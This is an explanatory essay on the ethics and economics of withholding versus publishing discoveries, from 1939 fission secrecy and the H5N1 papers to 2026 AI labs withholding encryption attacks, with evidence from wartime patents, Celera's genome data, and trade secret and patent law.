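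On March 31 Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Authors would keep sending papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a group in Washington agreed to hold back its results, and Niels Bohr joined although he doubted it would work. The French were the main group that had not agreed.

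Joliot's team replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, since an American press release had already reported neutrons from fission. Szilard answered that the release concerned a harmless side effect. Joliot cabled back that he wanted to publish now. He disliked secrecy on principle, and he and his colleagues also doubted that every laboratory would keep to the pact. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They expected copies to reach Germany anyway. A bomb also seemed remote, because nobody had thought seriously about separating the rare form of uranium that could make one.

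*Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission on April 22 (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. Weart writes that the paper set off official research programmes in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union. He judges that Szilard's effort came "within an inch of success" before failing disastrously.

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but American scientists kept publishing. Szilard asked a US government committee to impose secrecy. The only answer he got, in April 1940, was an admiral's suggestion that the physicists censor themselves. He had already withheld a paper of his own, which concluded that a nuclear reactor would probably work.

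That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and their result suggested that graphite, a form of carbon, would work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, eventually asked him to keep the result secret, and he did.

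In May Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to hold back a paper that described, without his realising it, the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later named plutonium. Three weeks later the *Physical Review* published a letter from two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had observed the first step of that route. Both were experts in a neighbouring field, but they had not noticed that their work was relevant to fission. Voluntary silence depends on authors recognising what is dangerous.

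The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a stronger system for withholding papers. He headed a subcommittee of the National Research Council and, on his own initiative, asked journal editors to send him any paper related to fission. His committee circulated the papers by mail, cleared the harmless ones for publication, and restricted the rest to a small group of researchers. It promised the authors eventual publication under the original date. Within weeks, American physicists had stopped publishing sensitive work on fission, more than a year before the United States entered the war and without any government involvement. But the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred from their silence that the Americans were working on a bomb.

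### How much the silence about graphite mattered

In Heidelberg in January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons. A good moderator has low absorption, which physicists measure in millibarns. Werner Heisenberg had predicted 3 millibarns for carbon, and a colleague had calculated that a chain reaction was possible up to 7.8. Bothe and Jensen's result was 7.5, give or take 1, and Bothe concluded that carbon was unsuitable. Germany turned to heavy water but never obtained enough. Weart thought that Fermi's number, if published, could have redirected the German work and might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

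Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute the usual story that Germany gave up graphite because of Bothe's mistake. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data. Bothe did overestimate how strongly carbon itself absorbs neutrons, mainly because his graphite contained boron, a very strong neutron absorber, and because he relied on a faulty older measurement that the Americans also used. But his graphite was indeed poor, with an absorption cross-section of about 7.7 millibarns, against 4.1 for the graphite the Americans made for their first reactor in 1942. It was probably the purest carbon that German industry made in large quantities.

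The Americans did better largely because they found an exceptionally clean petroleum coke in Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42 and had the wartime authority to take over a manufacturer's production. Germany had received no American petroleum coke since January 1940 and was short of every kind of coke for making steel. Fermi's secret number was also less reliable than it looked. His result of 3 millibarns was close to the modern value for pure carbon, but almost certainly by mistake, because the commercial graphite he measured contained impurities. A repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9 millibarns.

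So publication would have given the Germans a partly accidental result that agreed with Heisenberg's own prediction. It could still have helped them, because Bothe might have suspected that his graphite was impure instead of blaming carbon itself. Wilhelm Hanle of Göttingen found the boron a few months later, and by March 1942 he had found a sugar so free of boron that testing it could have settled the matter. He remarked that the test would probably be worthwhile only if anyone was still considering carbon. By then the German army's review had ruled carbon out. The army knew about the boron but thought it practically impossible to make purer carbon.

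The belief that carbon was hopeless probably discouraged Germans from looking for a cleaner source, and Fermi's silence helped sustain that belief. But his silence probably wasn't decisive. Even with good data, the Germans had a reason to prefer heavy water, since their own calculations showed far more neutron multiplication with it for the same amount of uranium. Popp, de Klerk and Reed conclude that Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs, but only if it had started an aggressive, coordinated project by about mid-1940. Fermi made his measurement that April, so even prompt publication would have left very little time.

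The French paper of 1939 is stronger evidence for withholding, because governments acted on it. Withholding it might have gained only months, since so many physicists were already interested in fission, but those months could have mattered a great deal with a war about to start.

### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

Biologists had a similar argument in peacetime. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, found ways to make viruses carrying H5N1's main surface protein spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked both journals to publish the general conclusions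 but leave out the methods and the details of the mutations.

The board feared that someone could use the papers to cause a pandemic. Its critics replied that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds and poultry. The board had hoped that the government would pass the missing details to scientists with a legitimate need, but officials could not find a workable way to do it. Meanwhile, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but it lasted about a year. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a further delay.

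The board looked at revised versions in March and changed its mind, voting unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's. The members had heard new information about the experiments, and the majority thought the revised papers would not immediately enable anyone to do harm. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with their methods and mutations included.

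Supporters of withholding can point out that the board was able to change its mind in March only because it had been cautious in December, since it could not have undone publication. But its request for redaction came too late to deal with the idea hazard. Fouchier had described his work at a conference in September 2011, and newspapers around the world reported the dispute, so anyone interested already knew that such a virus was possible. No known attack has used the papers, which is reassuring but weak evidence, because very few people have both the skill and the wish to start a pandemic.

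Withholding is easier to justify for attacks on encryption than for dangerous mutations in one respect. Defenders can replace a weak encryption scheme without knowing how the attack works, but health officials have to know which mutations are dangerous in order to look for them.

### The labs' argument in 2026

The labs' case depends heavily on that difference. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act", and defenders can use that time without seeing the attack. Geo News reported that Google and Mozilla sped up their moves to stronger encryption after the December announcement, which is some evidence that a warning is enough to make large organisations act. Smaller organisations may find this harder, and many of them depend on suppliers to make the change.

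The risk of theft is another reason to share the details with few people, but it also limits what withholding can achieve. If a foreign agency copied the research without anyone noticing, it could read messages that everyone else still thought were safe, and the labs would still believe they had time. A lab that withholds a finding therefore has a duty to guard it well, and outsiders cannot check whether it does.

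Altman went further than the joint statement when he defended government control on a podcast. He called codebreaking research a "huge national security issue". According to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s Altman says US government to oversee cryptography*, he thought the government should decide who sees what, in what order things happen and how algorithms are verified. He said this would require the government and the companies to work together more closely.

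Altman also expects AI models to keep finding major weaknesses in encryption, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI奥尔特曼：密码学是“重大国家安全议题”，美国政府有权监管* (2026). He sees no need to panic but thinks everyone should move quickly to safer systems. If he is right, the arrangement he describes would have the government making such decisions for years, not just in an emergency.

Christopher Soghoian, the security expert who thinks the NSA's effort will fail, told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". This is a serious objection to a lasting monopoly but a weaker one to delay, because the secret would have to hold only until most defenders have switched. The labs wrote that theirs "are not the only research labs", which is a reason to hurry and not to count on the secret lasting long.

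Altman's claim about the government needs a separate defence. Officials know more than the companies about foreign spies and answer, at least indirectly, to voters. But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting American systems, so it can benefit from a weakness until its foreign targets fix it. That gives it an interest in secrecy that the public may not share.

### When each holder decides alone

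There is a reason not to let each holder of a secret decide alone whether to publish it, even if all of them want only the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, point out that a secret becomes public if even one holder chooses to publish it. The holder who most underestimates the danger will therefore decide for everyone. The more holders there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them has badly misjudged the danger.

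Suppose that publishing an attack would do net harm, with a true value of −1. Each holder estimates this value with a normally distributed random error that has a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. A single holder has a probability *p* of about 16 percent of wrongly publishing. If *N* holders judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The table compares this with a majority vote that everyone obeys.

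| Number of holders | Harmful publication if each decides alone | Harmful publication after a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 9 | 79% | 1% |

Each holder is no more reckless in the last row than in the first. With AI discoveries, every lab that rediscovers a secret becomes another holder, so a secret that is fairly safe with two careful companies may not be safe a year later, when nine have it.

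Holders who cannot talk to one another can still allow for the problem by publishing only if their estimate is more than slightly favourable. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under certain assumptions about how good or bad such initiatives usually are, each of four holders should publish only if the estimate is above 1. In the example, this cuts the chance of a harmful publication from 50 percent to 9 percent. If publication would do good, with a true value of +1, at least one of the four would still publish 94 percent of the time. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse mainly affects people who fail to allow for it, so it is not a flaw of collective action as such.

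Another remedy is to let one party decide for everyone, which is roughly what Altman proposes. Who decides hardly matters in the model. Letting the tallest person decide, for example, would cut the risk with five holders from 58 percent to 16. So the curse is a reason to have a single decision, but not to prefer the NSA to, say, a panel of cryptographers. Bostrom and colleagues warn that deferring to existing institutions can mean deferring to biased ones. National laws leave the same problem between countries, because the government keenest on an action is the most likely to allow it.

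The real cases fit the model only in part. Joliot may have underestimated the danger, but he also wanted to protect his funding and expected others to publish anyway. Such rivalry makes publication more likely than the table shows. But researchers at the AI labs have similar training and talk to many of the same officials, so they probably make similar mistakes. If their mistakes were identical, nine holders of a discovery would be no more dangerous than one.

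History also supports deferring to the group less strongly than the arithmetic might suggest. Bostrom and colleagues admit that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another reply, builds on that admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that the curse may once have offset an excessive respect for authority that scientists no longer have.

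The curse can also cause too much secrecy. If publication requires everyone's consent, the most fearful holder decides whether to publish. If five parties each have a veto over publishing something with a true value of +1, at least one of them will wrongly block it 58 percent of the time. Anthropic and OpenAI have consulted the government closely on what to disclose, and outsiders don't know which of them, if any, has a veto.

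## The case for publishing, and what secrecy has cost science

When someone wrongly blocks a publication, the harm is hard to see. If a dangerous method leaks, investigators can often find the victims, but nobody can identify the drug or the safer cipher that another scientist would have developed from an unpublished paper. People who favour publishing by default think this makes the holders of secrets too cautious. Many of them accept exceptions, but they want anyone who withholds a finding to justify it.

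### Merton, Kerckhoffs and Bohr

In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton described the norms he thought scientists hold one another to. One is that findings belong to the whole scientific community, since every discoverer builds on other people's work. (Merton called this norm "communism", but later writers usually prefer "communalism".) The discoverer gets recognition, which normally requires publication. Merton saw secrecy as the opposite of this norm. He mentioned the eighteenth-century scientist Henry Cavendish, whom people admired for his genius but thought selfish for leaving so much unpublished.

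Merton's norm of sharing findings fits AI discoveries rather well, because AI models learned much of their science from other people's papers. But it works only if the discoverer values recognition more than secrecy. That was true of the Navier–Stokes proof but probably isn't of a faster way to train a model. Investors in AI companies also never agreed to follow Merton's norms.

Modern cryptographers usually publish their designs so that others can attack them, because designers are bad at finding their own mistakes. This goes further than the rule Auguste Kerckhoffs, a language teacher in Paris, proposed in 1883. He wrote that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy learns how it works, so that only the key has to be secret. An army can replace a key in minutes, but it can't easily replace a method that hundreds of officers have learned, and the enemy will eventually capture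 an officer or a copy of the instructions.

The encryption in which the labs found weaknesses in 2026 falls well short of Kerckhoffs's standard. Its users' safety now depends partly on a few companies and agencies keeping an attack secret, and if the attack leaks, new keys may not help. This is a strong reason to replace the encryption but a weaker reason to publish the attack, because Kerckhoffs's principle is only about what designers should assume an enemy knows.

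Niels Bohr was more concerned with relations between states. He had joined the physicists' attempt at silence in 1939, but he came to fear that secrecy about the atomic bomb would start an arms race, because each power would assume the worst about what the other was hiding. In 1944 he tried to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready. They refused, and agreed that someone should make sure Bohr was not leaking information to the Russians. In June 1950 he wrote an open letter to the United Nations calling for an "open world", in which information would move freely between countries. The Korean War began sixteen days later, and the letter had little effect.

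Bohr wanted openness on all sides. A lab that published an attack unilaterally would give foreign codebreakers the method and get nothing in return, so his letter supports an agreement between governments more than publication by any one company. But his worry about suspicion does apply to 2026, because the American warnings left rival governments to guess how serious the weaknesses were.

### Continuing research while withholding methods

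A lab can withhold a method and still continue the research. Shafi Goldwasser (2026) drew this distinction in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* on December 4, the day before the labs' joint statement. She called responsible disclosure essential for discoveries that threaten encryption already in use, particularly when people need time to assess and repair the damage, but she objected to slowing the research itself. She argued that cryptography is strong largely because researchers have spent decades attacking it in the open, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of labs.

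By this standard, Anthropic and OpenAI could be right to withhold their methods while the NSA was wrong to ask for a pause. That helps explain why the two companies could cite Goldwasser to defend their secrecy.

Goldwasser won the 2012 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it. *Fortune* disclosed this above her article. The company benefits if customers trust cryptography, and most practical homomorphic encryption relies on structured lattices, the subject of Anthropic's November papers. Readers may therefore want to discount her reassurance about those papers a little, although the outside reviewers reached much the same view. Her distinction between disclosure and research can be judged separately from her financial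 interest.

Soghoian doubts that anyone can keep a monopoly over mathematics, and he is less willing to leave the matter to the government. Geo News quoted him as saying that the NSA's plans amount to "nationalising" AI-based encryption research. If he is right that foreign companies will do the work anyway, a pause shortens the lead it is meant to protect. Anthropic reportedly lost almost two months, which would be about two thirds of a 90-day lead. The comparison is rough because the 90 days refer to AI models in general, while the pause affected only cryptography. A foreign lab with equally good models might also have no interest in the problem, or might be keeping its own results secret.

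The cryptographer Matthew Green thought the timing of Anthropic's attacks on HAWK and a shortened version of AES was lucky. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), posted the day after Anthropic published the attacks, he pointed out that the world is already replacing its public-key encryption, so an attack that surfaces now can change what people adopt. HAWK had a real chance of becoming a standard, but now it very likely won't become one. If the attack had surfaced ten years later, banks and phone makers might have had to replace HAWK just after installing it.

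Green also explained why public-key schemes need this scrutiny more than ciphers such as AES. Designers deliberately make ciphers like AES messy and hard to untangle, whereas public-key schemes need tidy mathematical problems. People have found only a handful of problems that work, and Green thinks too few researchers have studied even the older schemes, such as RSA, for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist.

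The HAWK attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, according to Green. It combined well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. Secrecy is less useful for such attacks, since anyone with a comparable model and the same published papers could find them too.

Green's argument about timing is weaker for encryption that people still use. Nobody depended on HAWK, so Anthropic could publish the attack without exposing anyone. Publishing an attack on elliptic curves halfway through the migration would expose everyone who had not yet moved. Green wrote in July, before the public knew of any such finding. He also acknowledged that AI might undermine all the hard problems public-key encryption relies on, in which case the good timing would not help much.

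Publication also helps establish whether a result is true. Green, who had used an unreleased model in his own research, warned that models are even better at producing misleading results that look real than at producing real ones. If a lab keeps a hard-to-check result secret, the result may be wrong without the lab knowing.

### The patent applications of the Second World War

Economists have measured how restricting access to knowledge affects research. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Daniel Gross (2022) studied a wartime American secrecy programme that makes a good test because it was large and ended abruptly. In July 1940 Congress authorised the Patent Office to order inventors to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm public safety or defence. From 1941, inventors who disobeyed could go to prison for two years.

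The office had issued 11,182 of these orders by mid-June 1945, covering about one patent application in 25. They dealt with radar, synthetic rubber and many other technologies. Of the cryptography applications from 1939 to 1945 that eventually became patents, 45 percent had received an order. On November 30, 1945, the office lifted nearly all the remaining orders, leaving fewer than 800, mostly on nuclear energy.

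Gross compared inventions kept secret for longer with those kept secret only briefly, because officials had picked out the important inventions for secrecy and comparing them with other patents would have been misleading. Once the secret patents were published, later patents cited them more than one and a half times as often as typical patents from the same field and year. A secrecy order on an application filed in 1940 delayed the patent by about two and a half years on average, while an order on one filed in 1945 caused almost no delay. If secrecy reduces later work, the 1940 inventions should have led to less of it than the 1945 ones, with each measured against other inventions from the same field and year.

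Patents kept secret longer did fare worse, but only if they came from inventors without contracts from the government's wartime research office. Among these inventors' secret patents, those filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely than those filed in 1940 to receive at least one later citation. Much of the gap came from citations by inventions filed three or four years after the original, and the gap then faded. People had apparently not forgotten the secret ideas for good, but a generation of inventions that would have built on them was missing. Patents from government contractors, who could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, had no detectable loss.

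The orders also discouraged inventors from working in the affected fields. Firms with a larger share of their wartime applications under secrecy were more likely to stop patenting in that field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. A firm whose applications in a field were all secret was an estimated 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–50 than a firm with almost none secret. Among firms with fewer than 20 patents before 1940, the gap was 67 points. Some firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents. Gross thinks a real fall in research is more likely, because larger firms would have been the ones to switch to trade secrets.

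Secret inventions were also largely missing from at least one company's product catalogues. Gross searched Du Pont's catalogues for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

Supporters of withholding can also cite this study. New technical words from the secret patents' titles did not become more common in books or other patents until 1945, when their use jumped. So the orders seem to have kept the inventions out of public view, though word counts cannot show whether a spy had copied an application. Gross measured how secrecy harmed inventors, but did not try to estimate how many lives it saved by keeping radar designs from Germany. For some of these inventions, secrecy may well have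 done more good than harm.

The study is more useful for predicting who would lose from secrecy about AI discoveries than how much they would lose. Labs and companies that the government briefs roughly resemble the wartime contractors, who could share what they knew with selected partners. A university cryptographer without a clearance is more like the small firm. The lasting retreat from affected fields may be less of a worry, since a frontier lab can move thousands of AI agents back to cryptography in a day, whereas a chemical company has to rebuild a laboratory. The human experts who check the agents' work might be harder to win back, though.

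The Patent Office can still issue secrecy orders, though it does so much less often than it once did. It issued 1,171 between 2005 and 2015, about one for every 5,000 applications. These orders work through the patent system, so they are of little use against a lab that finds an attack and never tries to patent it.

### The genes that Celera sequenced first

Knowledge can also lose much of its value to others when its owner only restricts access to it. The economist Heidi Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied this in the race to sequence the human genome. The publicly funded Human Genome Project required its laboratories to post new sequences on an open website within 24 hours. Its private rival, Celera, published a draft genome in 2001 that included 1,682 genes the public project had not yet sequenced. Celera controlled the data on each of those genes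 until the public project also sequenced that gene, in 2002 or 2003.

Celera restricted the use of its gene data but did not keep it secret. Anyone could view the data on the company's website or ask for a free DVD, and academics could use it for non-commercial research. But users could not redistribute it, and companies had to negotiate a licence for any product based on it. Even a short lead was evidently worth a lot to pharmaceutical companies, which reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access although they knew that the public project would release the same sequences within about two years.

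By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 on each of the other genes sequenced in 2001. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3 percent of the Celera genes and 5.4 percent of the others. But the public project had deliberately started with some of the medically important genes, so Celera's genes may have been less promising to begin with.

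To deal with this problem, Williams adjusted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, and she compared research on the same gene before and after it became free. She also compared 1,047 Celera genes that the public project reached in 2002 with 635 that it reached in 2003. Earlier research on a gene did not predict in which of those years the project would reach it, so the two groups should have been about equally promising. Overall, she estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent. She noted that an earlier study of genetically engineered mice had found an effect of similar size when DuPont's restrictions on them ended.

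Once the 2003 genes became free, scientists published on them about as often as on the 2002 genes, but they didn't make up for the lost year. The data are consistent with an extra year of restrictions leaving knowledge about a gene permanently a year behind. If that holds for other discoveries, withholding a useful theorem for two years would delay much of what people build on it by about two years.

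Celera would have gained from licensing others to develop tests for a fee, but one obstacle was that a company might have had to reveal its idea to Celera, which was developing its own products and could have copied it. Arrow's problem with selling information therefore affects buyers as well. Academics also had doubts. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students.

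The study does not show that the world would have been better off without Celera. Competition may have sped up the public project, which moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera entered the race. The study also does not show that total research fell by 20 to 30 percent, because some scientists probably worked on other genes instead.

The closest AI parallel to Celera is a lab that keeps a useful biological or chemical finding to itself or sells access to it. Full secrecy should discourage outsiders even more than Celera's terms did, because nobody can ask to license a finding they don't know exists. However, a lab with ten thousand AI agents might explore far more uses for its findings than Celera's scientists could for a gene. Less research would then go undone, but one company would own more of the results.

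### When the First World War divided science

The largest of these losses followed a break in communication between countries. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examines what happened when the First World War cut off scientists in Germany and its allies from those in Britain, France and the United States. After the war, scientists on the winning side boycotted their former enemies until 1926.

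Stamps in Harvard's library show that a German chemistry journal that had arrived 26 days after publication before the First World War took about 500 days in 1917. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918. Their citations of recent work from the enemy side fell by about 85 percent relative to citations of recent work from their own country. They kept citing the enemy's prewar papers, which suggests that they didn't know about the new research and weren't just refusing to credit it.

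Iaria and colleagues measured the damage by comparing fields that had depended on leading research from the enemy side with fields that had depended on such research from home. American biochemists, for example, had relied heavily on German work, while American biologists had not. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 percent compared with the biologists'. More generally, scientists who were cut off from the leading research in their field produced less Nobel-nominated work and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

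War disrupts science in many other ways, so the economists checked several. The scientists who had relied on foreign research did not die in unusual numbers. The results also held when the economists left out chemists, many of whom had been developing poison gas, and when they allowed for shocks to a particular field on one side of the war.

Losing access to the top 1 percent of research, as measured by citations, did at least twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3 percent. This finding seems the most relevant to frontier labs. The most productive scientists also lost the most. A lab that publishes a hundred ordinary papers and withholds its two best results could therefore be doing more harm to science than one would expect from the small share of work it withholds.

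But the 30 percent figure doesn't apply to a few secret discoveries. In 1914 scientists lost a whole literature, along with the conferences and letters that helped them make sense of it, whereas in 2026 the labs withheld some findings but published several others. A closer parallel to 1914 would be a future in which AI does most of the leading research and the labs stop publishing it.

After the boycott ended, the German mathematician David Hilbert said in his opening address to the 1928 International Congress of Mathematicians in Bologna, "For mathematics, the whole cultural world is a single country." He meant that mathematics needs free exchange to prosper. Soghoian made a different claim in his remark about a monopoly over mathematics, that nobody can prevent rivals from finding the same things. The two claims could both be true. If they are, secrecy would do the most harm to the people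 who obey it, because they would lose the benefits of exchange without stopping their rivals.

### What is lost when an attack stays secret

Someone who favours withholding can accept all these estimates and still object that they measure only the loss of useful knowledge. Celera's genes were not dangerous, and neither were most of the papers that didn't cross the front in 1917. None of the studies measures the harm an attack on encryption would do, so none can show that publishing one is worth the risk. They are most relevant to theorems, the causes of diseases and new materials, where publication is likely to help many people and the usual reason for secrecy is money. For information hazards, they show only that withholding does some harm.

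Keeping even a pure attack secret holds back some research, because cryptographers learn to design better schemes partly by studying how earlier ones failed. Anthropic and OpenAI have said that their findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, but outsiders cannot check whether the same idea, taken further, might. If it could, the people best placed to notice may be academic specialists who have not seen it. Showing the attack to a few of them in confidence, as Anthropic did with its lattice results before publication, would reduce this risk, but it would also mean more people could leak it.

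The harm to science also depends on how long secrecy lasts, and the wartime patent programme shows how temporary secrecy can drag on. Four agencies reviewed the patent applications. Any one of them could have an invention made secret, but all four had to agree before the Patent Office lifted an order, and getting their agreement could take six months. One official wrote in 1945 that the "natural tendency" was to be cautious and leave the order in place. Most orders ended only when the office set a single date for lifting nearly all of them and made the agencies list the exceptions they wanted. In 1951 Congress limited each order to one year unless an agency renewed it. Anthropic and OpenAI have not announced a date for publishing their methods or for reconsidering whether to publish them.

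## The case for commercial secrecy

Companies usually keep discoveries secret to make money from them, and economists have a serious argument for letting them. Suppose a chemical company spends $100 million looking for a cheaper process and finds one that saves $20 million a year. If nobody else learns it for ten years, the company doubles its money. If rivals copy it within months, competition pushes prices down, so customers get the savings and the company never recovers its $100 million. The public benefits from that one discovery, but the company will be slower to pay for the next search.

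Research is also risky, and Arrow pointed out that insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. He thought the best remedy within private enterprise was for large corporations to run many small projects at once, so that the successes pay for the failures. OpenAI did roughly this in September 2026, when it had its agents work on all the open prize problems and settled one. A company can keep doing this only if some of its successes earn money.

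The argument for secrecy can still apply when AI makes discoveries cheaper, because somebody first has to pay for the model. The Navier–Stokes proof cost several million dollars in computing, far less than a new drug, but that was on top of the cost of the model. Sprankling observes in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* that the people who build an AI system and bring its inventions to market need a legal incentive, even though the system itself does not.

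### Arrow's paradox

Everyone is often better off if a discoverer sells a finding to someone who can make better use of it. But buyers can't value information until they have it, a problem now called Arrow's paradox. A lab that asks a carmaker to pay $50 million for a cheaper way to make batteries can't show that the method is worth the price without revealing it. Arrow thought buyers might rely instead on the average value of similar information in the past, which would give the owners of unusually good discoveries the most reason not to sell.

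Sellers can get around the problem by asking the buyer to sign a confidentiality agreement first, or by showing what a method achieves without showing how it works. Leppala (2013) argues that buyers of unprotected information also pay for a seller's capability and reliability, so the first seller may not lose the whole market after one sale. This should help a frontier lab more than an inventor with a single idea, because the lab can build a reputation over many sales.

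In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind, announced IsoDDE, a system that predicts how proteins and potential drugs interact. Isomorphic Labs (2026) called its announcement "a glimpse at a subset" of what the system could do. Scientific American reported that the company's 27-page technical report impressed scientists in the field but gave them little idea of how to achieve similar results. By contrast, Google DeepMind had described its earlier AlphaFold systems in detail in journals and let other researchers use them.

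A drug company can learn from the report roughly what IsoDDE is worth, though it has to trust Isomorphic's own account of the tests. Isomorphic also uses the system in several of its own drug programmes, according to Clinical Laboratory International. So it can profit from IsoDDE even if it never sells access.

### Patents and trade secrets

A patent gets around Arrow's paradox. The inventor publishes a description detailed enough for other experts to make the invention, and in exchange gets the sole right to the invention for a limited time. The inventor can then show it to any buyer, because using it without paying would be illegal. Everyone else can learn from the description immediately and use the invention freely once the patent expires. Trade secret law offers a weaker right but does not require publication.

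| | Patent | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | A new, useful and non-obvious invention | Almost any information that is valuable because others lack it |
| What the owner must do | Apply, name a human inventor, and publish | Take reasonable steps to keep it secret |
| How long it lasts | About 20 years | Until the secret gets out |
| If someone else finds the same thing | The finder needs the owner's permission to use it | The finder may use it or publish it |

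Sprankling sets out several tests a company must pass to win a trade secret case in the United States. The information must give its owner more than a trivial advantage because competitors don't know it. Competitors must also be unable to work it out easily by honest means, or it counts as "readily ascertainable". The company must have made reasonable efforts to protect it, for example with passwords and confidentiality agreements. And the defendant must have done something wrong, such as stealing the secret, bribing an employee, or breaking a promise to keep it confidential.

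Reverse engineering is legal, so anyone may buy a product and take it apart to see how it works. Independent discovery is also legal, so a company that has guarded a method for years has no claim against a rival whose AI agents find it next week. The rival may even publish the method, ending the secret for both. Defenders of commercial secrecy can therefore argue that it restricts other people less than a patent does, since it never forbids them to use what they discover themselves.

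Nobody can patent a theorem. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law* (2026) explains that American courts exclude laws of nature and abstract ideas, including mathematical formulas, from patent protection, so Einstein could not have patented *E* = *mc*². A company may be able to patent a specific technical use of new mathematics, but it must either publish the mathematics itself or keep it secret.

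In Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), the law professor Camilla Hrdy lists further reasons for AI companies to keep their algorithms and training methods secret rather than patent them. Such information is easy to keep secret, while a patent application can become public after only 18 months. A patent might also be nearly useless, since its owner would struggle to find out whether a rival was running the patented algorithm on its own computers.

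### When a machine makes the invention

A US patent also requires a human inventor, which is a problem for inventions made by AI. The Federal Circuit, the American appeals court for patents, held this in *Thaler v. Vidal* in 2022, because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual". Stephen Thaler had applied for patents on two inventions and named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor of both. He also lost in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, and at the European Patent Office. South Africa, which does not require a substantive examination, granted his application.

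The American ruling left open what happens when people invent something with AI's help. In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) told its examiners to ask whether a person had contributed significantly to the invention, but it withdrew that advice in November 2025. Its replacement, *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, even when it generates ideas. A person must still have conceived the invention, which means having had in mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention", not just a general goal or a research plan.

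Deciding who conceived a molecule is simple when a chemist thinks of it and uses AI to test it, but much harder when the AI generates it. In one 2025 antibiotic project, AI models generated nearly 30 million candidate structures, and the researchers made and tested 22 compounds. One worked well against a dangerous bacterium, but no person had its structure in mind before a model produced it. It is unclear whether the researchers conceived it when they defined the task, when they picked it from the list, or never.

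The new guidance instructs examiners to be more flexible and readier to grant patents, but the law is the same (Rich and Borella, 2025). Patents are therefore easier to get but no safer, because the guidance does not bind the courts. A competitor accused of copying can still argue that AI, not the named inventor, came up with the invention.

The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026) reported in November a warning from the American law firm Nixon Peabody that a single claim without a human inventor might invalidate a whole patent, including the claims to which people had contributed. Judges had not yet ruled on the USPTO's approach to inventions made with AI. The firm advised companies to record exactly what they had asked the AI to do. Telling a model to search particular patients' genes for ones that meet stated conditions is better evidence of human conception than asking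 it to find possible cancer treatments. The firm suggested considering a trade secret instead of a patent when an invention has no clear human inventor.

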